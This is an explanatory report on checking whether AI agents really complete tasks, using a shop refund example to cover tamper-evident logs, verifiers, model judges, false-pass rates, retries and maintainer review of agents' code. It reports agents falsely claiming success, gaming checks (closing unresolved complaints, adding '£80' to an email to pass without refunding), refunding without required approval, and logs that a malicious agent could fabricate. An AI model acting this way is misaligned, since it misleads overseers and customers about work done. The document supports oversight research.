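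A Merkle tree makes large logs easier to check. Software hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains, the root. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

*root* = *H*(*H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), *H*(*H*(*c*), *H*(*d*)))

To show that *c* belongs to the log, the shop discloses *c*, *H*(*d*) and *H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)), and the auditor recomputes the root. For a log of a million entries, 20 such hashes are enough. In a simple chain, the auditor would need every entry from *c* to the last. The customer could check that the log contains her refund without seeing anyone else's.

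The operator cannot rebuild the log without detection if an outside witness holds a copy of the final hash that the operator cannot change. If the witness received 37 on Friday afternoon, a chain that ends in 94 is a different one. Sharif's format can hold a token from a timestamping authority, an outside service that signs a hash together with the time it received it. The operator can still rewrite anything that has not yet reached the witness, so sending the hash once a day leaves up to a day's entries open to change.

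### What an intact chain leaves open

The method protects only what goes into the hash. Stone's format hashes seven fields of each entry, including the tool's name, the time and the cost, but leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs. Somebody could therefore change the refund in the inputs from £80 to £8, and the chain and its signature would still verify. An optional feature hashes the whole bundle into the next one, which would catch the edit. A shop that adopts a log format should check which fields the hash covers.

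A chain also cannot show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. Stone states that a malicious agent could invent its actions and still produce a valid chain. Wang and colleagues make the same point about judgements, noting that a protected record can preserve a mistaken claim that the policy supported the refund.

Missing entries are harder to notice than altered ones. If somebody cuts the last entry from the refund log, the remaining hashes, 24 and 1, still form a valid chain. Sharif recommends a closing entry with a hash over the session and a count of its entries. But each session starts a new chain, so somebody could delete a whole session without breaking any other, and a failed attempt with its own session would be an obvious one to delete. Storing every session's final hash elsewhere would expose the loss. Numbering a contract's attempts in order would also help, because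 finding 5127-R2 without 5127-R1 suggests that an attempt is missing. The random identifiers in Sharif's format leave no visible gap.

These measures don't reveal actions that nobody logged. To find those, the auditor reconciles the log with records from a system that the agent doesn't control, such as the mail gateway that listed a fourth email in Zhao's constructed case. Let *L* be the set of refunds in the agent's log and *S* the set of refunds that the payment service lists under the agent's credential for the same period.

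| Result | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| In *S* but not in *L* | The recorder missed a refund, someone removed the entry, or another person used the credential |
| In *L* but not in *S* | The request failed, the service is slow, or the entry is false |
| In both, with different details | One record is wrong, or someone changed the refund later |

Matching records works best if both sides store the same identifier, since clocks differ and two refunds can have the same amount. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that systems pass along a shared trace identifier, while the user's side, the agent and the outside service each write their own records. In their example, a customer asks for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that she cannot cancel. Three agents handled the booking, and only linked records from all three would show which one went wrong.

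Reconciliation has limits too. It covers only systems that the auditor knows about and can query. It reveals little about what the agent read, because many services keep no lasting record of reads. It also works poorly if staff and agents share a login, which is a good reason to give every agent its own credential.

### Proof of Execution

Reconciliation finds unlogged actions after the damage is done. Rhodes and Kang try to prevent them by dividing the work among four components. A planner, usually a language model, proposes an action. A gateway allows or refuses it and signs the decision. An effector, the only component with credentials that can change anything, carries out the allowed actions. A recorder seals the log entries in order.

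The effector must send the recorder an entry and receive a sealed acknowledgement before it commits a change. If only the effector has the credentials to make changes, every change inside the system's boundary has an earlier entry. An entry doesn't prove that the change happened, because the effector could crash after receiving the acknowledgement but before making the change. If the entry is for a refund, someone still has to check the payment service to confirm that the refund went through.

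A validator then tests the record. After checking that the entries are well formed, it applies five conditions:

- The gateway authorised the run while its contract was in force.
- Every change follows from a gateway decision that allowed that kind of action.
- Nothing changed after a refusal.
- The hashes, signatures and order of entries are intact.
- The recorded versions and inputs match those saved for replay.

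If all hold, the system issues a signed certificate. The contract here specifies who may act, with which capabilities, under which policy and for how long. Unlike the contract in the refund example, it does not specify what must be true at the end. A certified run could therefore refund the wrong charge if the gateway's rules permitted it. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that if a contract authorises harmful actions, the system will still produce a valid record of them.

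They prove a bound on the chance that a record passes although the run broke one of the system's guarantees. Assuming that the gateway's and recorder's signing keys are safe:

Pr(failure) ≤ negligible + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The negligible term in the bound is the chance that somebody forges a signature or finds two texts with the same hash. The other terms are the chances that a change escapes the log, that a step uses an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock runs backwards. The paper gives no values for these, and they depend on how well an institution manages its credentials and software. The bound is useful for separating what cryptography can secure from what administrators must secure, but reading it as a proof of safety would be misleading.

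In tests with 10,000 trials of each type of attack, the validator rejected every record with a bypassed gateway or an altered, reordered or deleted entry. It accepted every unaltered record. Rhodes and Kang say that this result follows from the design and confirms that the mechanism works, not that it is secure. The validator could not detect a change that never reached the recorder. The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds to a run on one machine, which hardly matters if the model takes seconds to answer. Nobody has yet reported how it performs across many machines.

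### Competing log formats

The formats from Sharif and Stone and the architecture from Kühlewind and Birkholz are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. None is an adopted standard, although Stone's has "Standard" in its full title. The IETF lists Sharif's March version and Kühlewind and Birkholz's September version as individual drafts, with no IETF stream responsible for either. A draft lasts at most six months unless its author renews it, and Stone's March version expired in September.

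The drafts disagree mainly about who should control the log. Sharif lets an agent keep its own log in some cases. In *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that operates the log signs every statement, so that an agent cannot forge its own history. Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, gives the records to an independent custodian and sets rules for detecting gaps in their sequence.

Sparysh and Verteletskyi (2026), in *PALA-1*, address robots and other modest hardware that cannot reach an outside witness. *Verifiable ACRs* (2026) focuses on a common format into which different vendors' records can be translated. Formats can be incompatible even when they use the same hash function. Sharif hashes the whole entry and Stone hashes seven fields joined by colons, so a checker for one will reject a valid log in the other.

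Wang and colleagues reviewed agent-monitoring and provenance systems and found none whose description showed that its traces were tamper-evident. As described, the systems write to a log that the operator could edit, shorten or reorder. The review covers 71 published works that they selected by following citations, so commercial products may do better.

### Storage, privacy and retention

The entries themselves take little space. In Rhodes and Kang's prototype, a typical run of eight events compressed to 1.1 KB, so 10,000 runs a day would need about 330 MB for a month. That figure excludes captured inputs such as documents and tool replies, which could add 10 to 100 times as much for an agent that reads long texts. Even then, a month of records would take roughly 3 to 33 GB, which most institutions can afford to store.

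The contents of traces are a bigger problem than their volume. A complete trace of the refund includes the customer's name, complaint and card details, and other traces may include passwords or confidential documents. Wang and colleagues call for institutions to limit what they collect, who can read it and how long they keep it. They also point out that removing sensitive material may remove what a verifier needs.

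Sharif stores only hashes of the raw inputs and outputs in the log. Any institution that needs the originals must keep them in a separate system with its own access rules. An auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the agent sent £80 or £8, and can only use it to confirm that a saved copy of the request matches the original.

Hashing also does little to hide short or predictable data. There are only 100,000 possible refund amounts up to £1,000, and a computer can hash them all almost instantly and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing prevents this, provided the institution stores the value with the protected original and deletes the two together.

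Deleting an entry breaks the chain, because the next hash depends on it. Sharif replaces the entry's content with a "tombstone" that records the original hash and the date and reason for deletion. The checker then accepts the broken link. This lets customers have their data erased, but it also lets an operator erase an embarrassing entry, so somebody independent should approve each tombstone. It is simpler to keep personal data out of the chain from the start, in a separate store where it can be deleted.

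Sharif recommends keeping records for at least 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, or longer if the law requires it. A shop should also consider how long a customer has to dispute a refund. It needs to keep the log and the originals for the same length of time, because without the originals an auditor can verify every hash and still not know what the agent sent.

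## Verifiers and their verdicts

At 17:00 on Friday, the shop needs a verifier other than the agent to compare the refund with its contract. The verifier could be a program that queries the payment service, a language model that reads the agent's trace, or the refunds manager. Each uses different evidence, so their verdicts on the same refund may differ.

### What each kind of verifier can see

| Verifier | What it examines | How it might check a refund | What it can miss |
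|---|---|---|---|
| State check | Records of the system that the agent acted on | Ask the payment service for every refund on order 5127 | Anything the predicate leaves out, including how the agent got there |
| Test | The behaviour of software on chosen inputs | Run the refund software on 20 sample orders | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Proof | A formal description of the software, for every permitted input | Prove that the software never refunds more than the charge | Errors in the description or in its assumptions |
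| Model judge | Whatever text and tools it receives | Read the trace and decide whether the agent made the refund | Any state that the trace does not show |
| Human reviewer | Whatever the reviewer opens | Read the trace and look up the customer's account | Small errors in a long record |

Tests and proofs suit work whose output is software. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 500 real issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that runs hidden tests on an agent's change to a program (a patch). Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. A model then searched for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the human-written fix. A new test counted only if the agent's patch failed it and the human fix passed.

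The audit lowered the success rate to 58.2% because nearly a third of the patches that had passed every hidden test differed from the human fix on some input. The audit treats the human fix as correct, and some of the differences may not matter, but many doubtful patches had still passed the tests.

A proof covers every input that its specification permits, but most of the difficulty lies in getting the specification right. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct formal specification, about 95% of its patches passed the hidden tests, and also requiring a proof lowered that figure by only 0.9 percentage points. When the model had to write the specification from the issue, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit, and most of the rejected ones left part of the required behaviour unconstrained. A proof also depends on an accurate description of the surrounding code, and on the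 code people run matching the version in the proof.

Researchers often use human judgement as the standard for other verifiers, but people make mistakes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert re-examined 30 runs that human annotators had labelled successful and judged eight to be failures. In one, the agent was asked to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose a mobile screenshot.

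Longer records don't necessarily help reviewers. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a step-by-step display of an agent's work missed small errors with large effects. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident. It had no meaningful effect on their accuracy, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that the review was right.

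Errors in an agent's workflow can be hard to see when reviewers check only the final output. In one task in *From Review to Reuse* (2026), the agent read a spreadsheet's existing reviews but didn't use them to filter out old reviews before updating the spreadsheet. Reviewers had trouble seeing this in the finished spreadsheet, but a diagram of the workflow showed the missing link between the two steps.

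### Independence from the agent

Orzechowski's verifier is a program that runs outside the agent's session. It can read the service but not change it, and its readings never enter the agent's context. The program never reads the agent's claims, so they cannot become evidence for the verdict.

A second copy of the agent's model is less independent, even in a separate session, because it may make the same mistakes. In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt each of a set of banking, law and consulting tasks ten times. When all ten attempts agreed on a value, it was wrong 34% of the time. When they disagreed, the candidates included a correct answer for 74% of the claims, but the most common answer was correct for only 47%. Taking a vote would therefore have kept the shared errors and discarded many correct answers.

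Zhang and colleagues kept the same model as verifier but had it look for outside evidence. In their worked example, the task asks for a company's 2025 revenue. Two attempts take 100 million from a draft report, a third takes 120 million from the final report, and all three label the figure as dollars. One verifier session checks the version history and settles on 120 million. Another, assigned to challenge points on which the attempts agree, checks the source and finds that the currency is euros.

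Across five benchmarks, this method raised average scores by 6.2 points with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 6.4 with Opus 4.8, but many shared errors remained. In about 70% of those, the verifier had checked a correct intermediate result, and the error came in a later step.

Adding judges built on other models helps less than one might expect, because the same wrong answer can fool most of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight model judges. For checking the refund, one query to the payment service is more useful than having several models read the same trace.

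### When a verdict should be undetermined

If the payment service is down at 17:00, the verifier can't check whether the refund went through, so its verdict should be undetermined until it can read the service again. A pass could leave the customer without her money, and a fail could start a new attempt that sends her a second £80.

*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) separates two reasons for having no answer. An outcome is "unavailable" if nobody could check the requirement in the environment provided, and "failed" if the check or its review did not finish. Rerunning a check may help if it crashed, but not if the necessary evidence is missing.

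The same design separates requirements about the record from requirements about the world, and evidence from the record can neither satisfy nor refute a requirement about the world. The trace can establish that the agent sent a refund request, but the shop has to look outside the trace to confirm that the money reached the card. The design also requires conclusive evidence for a "refuted" outcome.

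Zhao also leaves the verdict undecidable when an email needed approval but a log has been lost and no surviving record contains the approval. The lost log counts as a separate finding, and the verdict includes what the operator should record next time.

Somebody has to follow up each undetermined verdict. A verifier that returned this verdict for every task would never issue a false pass, but it would be useless. An institution should therefore count undetermined verdicts alongside false passes and false rejections.

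### What a verdict record must hold

The verdict on the second refund attempt might look like this, with made-up details.

| Field | Entry | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract and attempt | Refund contract for order 5127, version 1; attempt 5127-R2 | To know what the verifier judged, and by which terms |
| Verifier | Program "refund-check", version 1.4, run by the finance systems team | To find every other verdict from a version that proves faulty |
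| Evidence read | The payment service's refunds for order 5127 and its list of changes under the agent's credential, with a saved copy and hash of each | To repeat the judgement on the same evidence |
| Time | Evidence read at 17:00:02; verdict at 17:00:03 | To tell whether the evidence was current |
| Verdict | Pass | To know the decision |
| Reason | One completed refund of £80.00 against charge 5127-B; no other account changed | To see which conditions the verifier checked |
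| Earlier verdicts | 5127-R1: fail, no refund issued | To know how many tries came before this pass |

For a model judge, the version should include the exact model release, the prompt and the settings, since a change to any of these can change the verdict. For a human reviewer, it should include the person's name and the instructions they followed.

The evidence field should list what the verifier relied on, which may be less than it had access to. In *RAILS* (2026), a design for settling transactions between agents, each verifier declares its role (such as policy checker or human arbiter), its confidence, and the evidence behind its verdict. *RAILS* assumes that this declaration is honest. It treats misreporting the evidence as an attack, which it calls "basis-laundering".

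A program can reduce the need for trust by fetching the evidence itself. The system in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) requires a source location for each claim and retrieves the source before accepting the claim. In one example, it rejects the claim that an agent emailed a report because it cannot retrieve the cited source. The system stores rejected claims as well as accepted ones, so an auditor can review both, and it attaches to each verdict a receipt listing the evidence used.

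Reasons for a verdict are easier to analyse if they come from a fixed list than if they are free text, which someone would have to read entry by entry. The verifier in *Actions with Receipts* (2026) returns separate codes for a hash that doesn't match, a misquotation, the wrong type of action and several other faults. With such codes, a shop could count how many refunds failed because of a wrong charge number and how many because the service was unreachable.

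If the refund arrives at 17:20, the late completion gets its own entry beside the failed verdict, as in the file-copying experiment.

### Five policies for accepting a task as complete

Orzechowski and colleagues compared verifiers by applying five policies to the same recorded trials. In addition to the file-copying task, they used a second task in the same storage service, which was to delete a file from every site. Success required the file's path to disappear and none of its data to remain at any site. Both tasks had a 30-second deadline.

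The trials used seven models from five families: GLM-4.7-Flash, GLM-5.2-FP8, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gemma-4-31B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama-3.3-70B. Each model attempted each task eight times with no injected fault, for a total of 56 trials per task. The agents met the contract in 33 copying trials and 40 deletion trials.

The policies used these rules:

- Self-report accepts the task if the agent says it is complete.
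- Call and health monitoring accepts it unless a call fails or the service raises an alarm.
- The transcript judge is Claude Sonnet 5, which reads the agent's trace and final answer but not the service's state.
- State at report time reads the service once, when the agent reports.
- State until deadline reads the service every three seconds until the deadline.

The table counts an undetermined verdict as a false rejection if the agent had met the contract.

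| Policy | Copying: false passes, of 23 failures | Copying: false rejections, of 33 successes | Deletion: false passes, of 16 failures | Deletion: false rejections, of 40 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | 21 | 9 | 12 | Not reported |
| Call and health monitoring | 14 | 1 | 11 | Not reported |
| Transcript judge | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| State at report time | 1 | 0 | 9 | Not reported |
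| State until deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros in the last row are true by definition, because the study uses that policy's verdicts as its reference. The other rows show how far each policy's verdicts departed from those of a check that read the service until the deadline. They do not show that the reference was right about anything outside its predicate, such as the contents of a copied file.

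The transcript judge avoided false passes by accepting very little. It passed 13 of the 33 successful copies and no deletions at all, although 40 had succeeded. It returned an undetermined verdict for 35 of those 40, which may have been reasonable since it could not see the service. Anyone relying on this judge would have had to recheck every successful deletion.

Reading the state once worked almost perfectly for copying but passed nine of the 16 failed deletions. So a check that works for one type of task may not work for another, even in the same service.

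In another 56 copying trials, the researchers added a 35-second delay to the transfer, so every attempt missed the deadline even though the calls succeeded and the service looked healthy. Monitoring accepted 47 of these failures, self-report accepted 37, the transcript judge accepted one, and the single reading of the state accepted none.

When the researchers rescored the copying trials with deadlines from 25 to 40 seconds, no comparison between policies changed direction.

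### Using the verdict as a gate

In new trials, Orzechowski and colleagues used the verdict to control a gate that withheld the agent's report of completion until the verifier had observed the required state. Until then, the system followed the contract's recovery policy.

The gate accepted 109 of 112 copying trials as complete, and the other three were reported as unverified. Later readings of the service contradicted none of the 109 completions, though with a sample of this size the true contradiction rate could be as high as 3.4%. The gate also accepted all 50 deletion trials as complete, and no later reading contradicted them. Six more deletion trials were planned, but their setup failed to produce a file copied to two sites.

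These totals include late work. All 56 copying trials without a fault eventually succeeded, but 29 did so only after a failed first attempt. With the injected delay, every first attempt missed its deadline, and 53 of the 56 trials succeeded later. The gate made reports of completion reliable and let agents try again, but it could not make a slow service meet the original deadline.

The choice between waiting and rerunning the agent also mattered. Always waiting would have completed at most 40 of the 56 trials without a fault, because waiting can't supply an operation the agent never performed. Always rerunning the agent would have been unnecessary in 13 of those trials and 39 of the delayed ones.

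The gate raised spending on models by 5 to 17%. That range comes from only the two models with direct billing records, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, and excludes the cost of the storage service. The verifier itself used little compute, taking about a third of one processor core to track 100 open contracts at once.

The results cover one service, two tasks and one kind of fault, and they exclude agents that deliberately try to evade the check. The gate also depended on a predicate that a program could read directly. Many institutions lack such a predicate and use a model to judge the transcript instead.

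### Model judges that read transcripts

Advani tested how well such judges detect false success. Of the 9,876 tau2-bench runs, 1,730 failed, and 616 of those were false successes, in which the agent claimed to have succeeded. This share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to write out its reasoning. In that model's false successes, the reasoning contained arguments that the action should have worked but no check of whether it had.

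Advani measured the judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

Five models judged the runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Advani tried five prompts, including a checklist and a version without the agent's closing message. The best combination of model and prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message, reached an AUROC of 0.64. Giving some judges the full task specification did not improve on that.

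The judges seem to have treated confident language as evidence of completion. Three of them scored runs with phrases such as "successfully updated" as much more complete than runs where the agent admitted failure, even when the claim of success was false.

Simple classifiers that detected false success from counts of words and word pairs did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data. They did not use the service's state either. They learned how particular agents write when they wrongly claim success, and what they learned transferred poorly between domains. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored between 0.66 and 0.70.

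Advani also reports that when each method flags the most suspicious tenth of runs, the classifier catches 72% of the false successes and the best judge catches 13%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The reported precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs for the classifier but roughly 45% for the judge. If 45% of runs are false successes, flagging a tenth of all runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on this mix, so it is safer to compare the AUROCs of 0.83 and 0.64.

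Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms even at that rate, so Advani recommends using it to choose which runs to check properly rather than to give verdicts. Rewording honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the result in roughly 20 to 25% of cases, for both classifiers and judges.

On AppWorld, the best judge reached 0.54 and the classifiers about 0.95. These figures are weak evidence of how well a current model would judge, because the AppWorld agents and most of the judges are much older models. Still, no judge, old or new, can learn from the trace alone what the service did afterwards.

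### Reusing a verifier on new cases

A shop will write one refund verifier and use it thousands of times, on orders with different customers, charges and histories. *AgentProofBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether verifier programs still work when reused this way. Two DeepSeek models, Flash and Pro, wrote programs to check tasks in office services such as Slack and Box. Each program could examine one starting state while the model was writing it. The researchers then froze the program and changed the starting state so that the same instruction required a different result.

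One instruction told the agent to assign a garden plot to Rashida and keep the plot's initial status. The status was "Active" when the model wrote the program and "Dormant" in the changed version. One program had stored the word "Active", so it rejected the correct result and accepted one where the agent had wrongly changed the status back to "Active". Another program for the same task read the initial status each time and made no mistakes.

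Of the 172 programs that judged every original case correctly, 160 also judged every changed case correctly, including a case that replayed the old answer. The other 12 each misjudged at least one changed case, and testing only on the original state would have missed these errors.

The researchers then let programs decide when an agent could deliver its work. They made 44 assignments of a program to an agent's task, each starting from two saved points. In 33 assignments, the program had made no errors on test cases for the new starting state, and the agent delivered correct work from both points in 32 of them. In the other 11, the program had made at least one error, and the agent delivered correct work from both points in one. This analysis was exploratory and covered 22 groups of related tasks.

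A faulty verifier can also damage correct work. In one case, an agent had correctly assigned two issues to the current Backend team. The verifier program had an earlier team stored and rejected the result without giving a reason. The agent then moved both issues to the earlier team, and the program passed them. Across the study, verifier programs withheld 17 pieces of work, of which 13 were correct.

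Agents that started partway through a task delivered correct work in 33 of 44 cases when a program controlled delivery, and in 42 of 44 when they only received a message asking them to finish the request and preserve completed work. Orzechowski's gate had good results with a different kind of verifier. An operator filled in a template to produce its predicate for each task, while Ning's programs had to work out each new requirement themselves, and some got it wrong. The contract for a refund should therefore supply the charge number each time, and the shop should test the verifier on orders the verifier's author never saw.

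Ning and colleagues also compared the programs with model judges that could query the service. On a set of tasks involving collections of items, with Flash as the model, the programs accepted 3.5% of faulty results and the judges 31.7%. The programs also accepted fewer valid results, 77.8% compared with 98.6%. In a separate timing test, a program typically took 0.58 seconds and a judge about 21 seconds. An organization that wants to avoid accepting faulty results would prefer the programs, provided it has staff to review the valid work they reject.

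In another study, GPT-6 Astra reviewed 195 final states without seeing the benchmark's labels. It called three indeterminate and agreed with the labels on 191 of the other 192. Unlike Advani's judges, it had records of the state from before and after the work. It is also a much newer model and worked on different tasks, so we can't determine from the two studies how much of the improvement came from having those records.

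### What a pass is worth

Every verifier so far makes some errors, so a manager who sees a pass needs to know how likely the work is to meet the contract. That depends on the agent as well as the verifier. Let *p* be the share of attempts that meet the contract, *s* the share of those that pass, and *f* the false-pass rate, the share of attempts that do not meet the contract but pass anyway.

Out of all attempts, a share *sp* meet the contract and pass. A share *f*(1 − *p*) do not meet it and also pass. The value of a pass is the first share divided by the total of both:

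P(met | pass) = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose the verifier passes 95% of good work (*s* = 0.95) and 10% of bad work (*f* = 0.10). The table shows the results for 1,000 attempts by a fairly reliable agent and 1,000 by an unreliable one.

| Out of 1,000 attempts | *p* = 0.6 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meet the contract | 600 | 200 |
| Meet it and pass | 570 | 190 |
| Do not meet it | 400 | 800 |
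| Do not meet it but pass | 40 | 80 |
| Passes that are correct | 570 of 610, or 93% | 190 of 270, or 70% |

With the same error rates, a verifier's passes are correct about 93% of the time in one case and 70% in the other. A shop that moves its agent from simple refunds to difficult disputes may therefore get less reliable passes, even if the verifier hasn't changed.

At *p* = 0.2, reducing the false-pass rate helps much more than passing more good work. If the verifier passed all the good work, the share of passed work that is good would rise only from 70% to 71%. If it passed 1% of the bad work instead of 10%, that share would rise to 96%.

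In the copying experiment, self-report accepted 24 successes and 21 failures, so agents' claims of completion were right 53% of the time. Call and health monitoring accepted 32 successes and 14 failures, so its passes were right 70% of the time.

The false-pass rate can also change with the agent. Iyengar finds on three programming benchmarks that wrong solutions from more capable models pass the tests more often. A pass can still be stronger evidence of a correct solution when the model is more capable, because fewer of its solutions are wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that solutions that passed basic tests were more likely to fail a fuller set if they came from weaker models. A team that upgrades its agent should measure *f* again, since the new agent's mistakes may be harder to catch.

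### Passing by trying again

Retries change the calculation because every bad attempt gets another chance to fool the verifier. Suppose the agent cannot do a task at all, so every attempt is bad. Each has a probability *f* of passing and 1 − *f* of failing. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*, so the probability of at least one pass is:

P(at least one pass in *k* tries) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

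If an agent may try an impossible task five times, a verifier that catches nine out of ten bad attempts (*f* = 0.10) will pass the task with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With ten tries, the probability is about 65%.

A pass on a late attempt is also less trustworthy than a pass on an early one. Suppose the agent can never do half of its tasks and succeeds on 60% of attempts at the other half, with *s* and *f* as before. If the first attempt passes, the work is correct about 80% of the time. If the first four attempts fail verification and the fifth passes, it is correct only about 17% of the time, because most of the remaining tasks are ones the agent cannot do. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports this pattern in mathematics problems, where the share of false passes rose with the number of attempts a model had needed.

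The 41% figure assumes that tries are independent, but in practice they often aren't. If an agent makes the same mistake on every try and a program checks it the same way, the result never changes. If 10% of such tasks contain a mistake that the program doesn't catch, the chance of a false pass stays at 10% however many times the agent tries.

Feedback can raise the chance above 41%. An agent that learns why the verifier rejected its work can change only the feature that caused the rejection and leave other faults unfixed. If a verifier reports only that the refund amount is missing from the customer's email, an agent could add "£80" to the email and pass without refunding anything.

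Shared difficulty also makes retries less useful for finding correct answers. Iyengar describes a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct answer to 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Asking the same judges again may not help either. Iyengar proves that a majority vote over more judge calls lowers the best achievable precision when it multiplies false passes by a larger factor than correct passes. Real model judges met this condition on one set of mathematics problems but not on a set of science questions.

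Stroebl and colleagues tested how many attempts are worthwhile when a wrong solution that passes the verifier does harm. Even when they ignored the cost of computing, the best number was often five or fewer. When the harm from a false pass outweighed the benefit of a correct solution, the best number for some weak models was zero. The argument applies only to verifiers that pass wrong solutions, so an agent can safely keep trying against a proof checker as long as the specification is right. For refunds, the shop should limit attempts in the contract and have someone check the account directly when a pass follows several failures.

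## Why passing a check is not the same as completing the task

Suppose the shop's verifier makes no mistake. At 17:00 on Friday it finds one completed refund of £80.00 against charge 5127-B and no changes to other accounts, so it records a pass. The work meets the contract and the pass is correct, but the customer may still have good reason to complain.

### Five ways a correct pass can mislead

The contract may omit something that matters. The refund contract covers the money but not what the agent told the customer. If the agent promised her the £80 by Monday and her bank takes ten days to credit it, she may spend money she doesn't have yet.

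The agent may have reached the right result in a way the rules forbid. For example, the refund policy may require a manager's approval, and the agent may have issued the refund without it. The payment service shows the same £80 refund either way.

The agent may have tried to pass the check instead of completing the task. If the shop scores agents by how many complaints they close each week, an agent can raise its score by closing complaints it hasn't resolved.

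A result that passes a check may later stop being true. A check on Friday may correctly confirm an £80 payment to a customer, but if she has closed her account, her bank may send the money back on Tuesday.

Finally, the output may be valid but unused. The shop might ask the agent for a report on why duplicate charges happen. The report may be accurate and on time, but if nobody opens it, the charges will continue.

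Most of the evidence on these cases comes from programming, where people often review a change after it has passed automated tests.

### What maintainers reject

A maintainer is a person who decides which changes go into a software project. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified issues. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code. To merge it is to accept it into the project.)

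METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the study's counts for each model, 265 of these changes had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They either accepted it or requested revisions and gave their main reason.

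METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had in fact merged, and they accepted only 68% of them. Because even good work often failed this review, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by the human rate:

adjusted rate = acceptance rate / 0.68

A model with 34% of its changes accepted therefore gets an adjusted rate of 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24.2 percentage points below the automated scores (standard error 2.7), and the unadjusted rates were 34.9 points below. These gaps imply that, on average, about 58% of the models' changes passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

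Maintainers are also not a perfect standard, since they approved only 68% of the human changes that their own projects had already accepted. On average, they rated the human changes about 90% ready, so much of the disagreement was probably about finishing touches. But the gap between the models' test results and the maintainers' judgments remained when METR counted any change rated more than 80% ready as a success. The models' success rate was still roughly half their pass rate on the tests.

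The maintainers rejected changes mainly because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, broke other code, or did not solve the problem in the issue. The tests did not cover style. A change that passes the tests without solving the problem is more worrying, because the tests missed what somebody had asked for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more of these failures than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it also had many more changes accepted. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but fewer of its changes failed the tests and more fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

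The gap also varied by project, from 18.3 points for scikit-learn to 43.1 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so that figure may partly reflect a strict reviewer.

METR also expressed the difference as a time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes based on the test results and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. Both figures are rough because the benchmark's tasks cover a narrow range of lengths.

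METR's main caveat is that each agent submitted its work once, with no chance to revise it after feedback. Human developers usually get that chance, so the study does not show that agents are unable to satisfy a maintainer. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run their projects' usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the human changes. However, METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. METR also found weak evidence that the gap was growing, but that result depended on which models it included.

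Newer models have not closed the gap, judging by a related benchmark that is not directly comparable. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 programming tasks for which maintainers wrote the criteria for an acceptable change. Some criteria are "blockers", meaning that a maintainer would not merge a change that failed them. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

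One task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. For now, the program prints the same text in the same place as it would if every line went through the function. If somebody later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new place. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but a test of the program's current output would pass the code.

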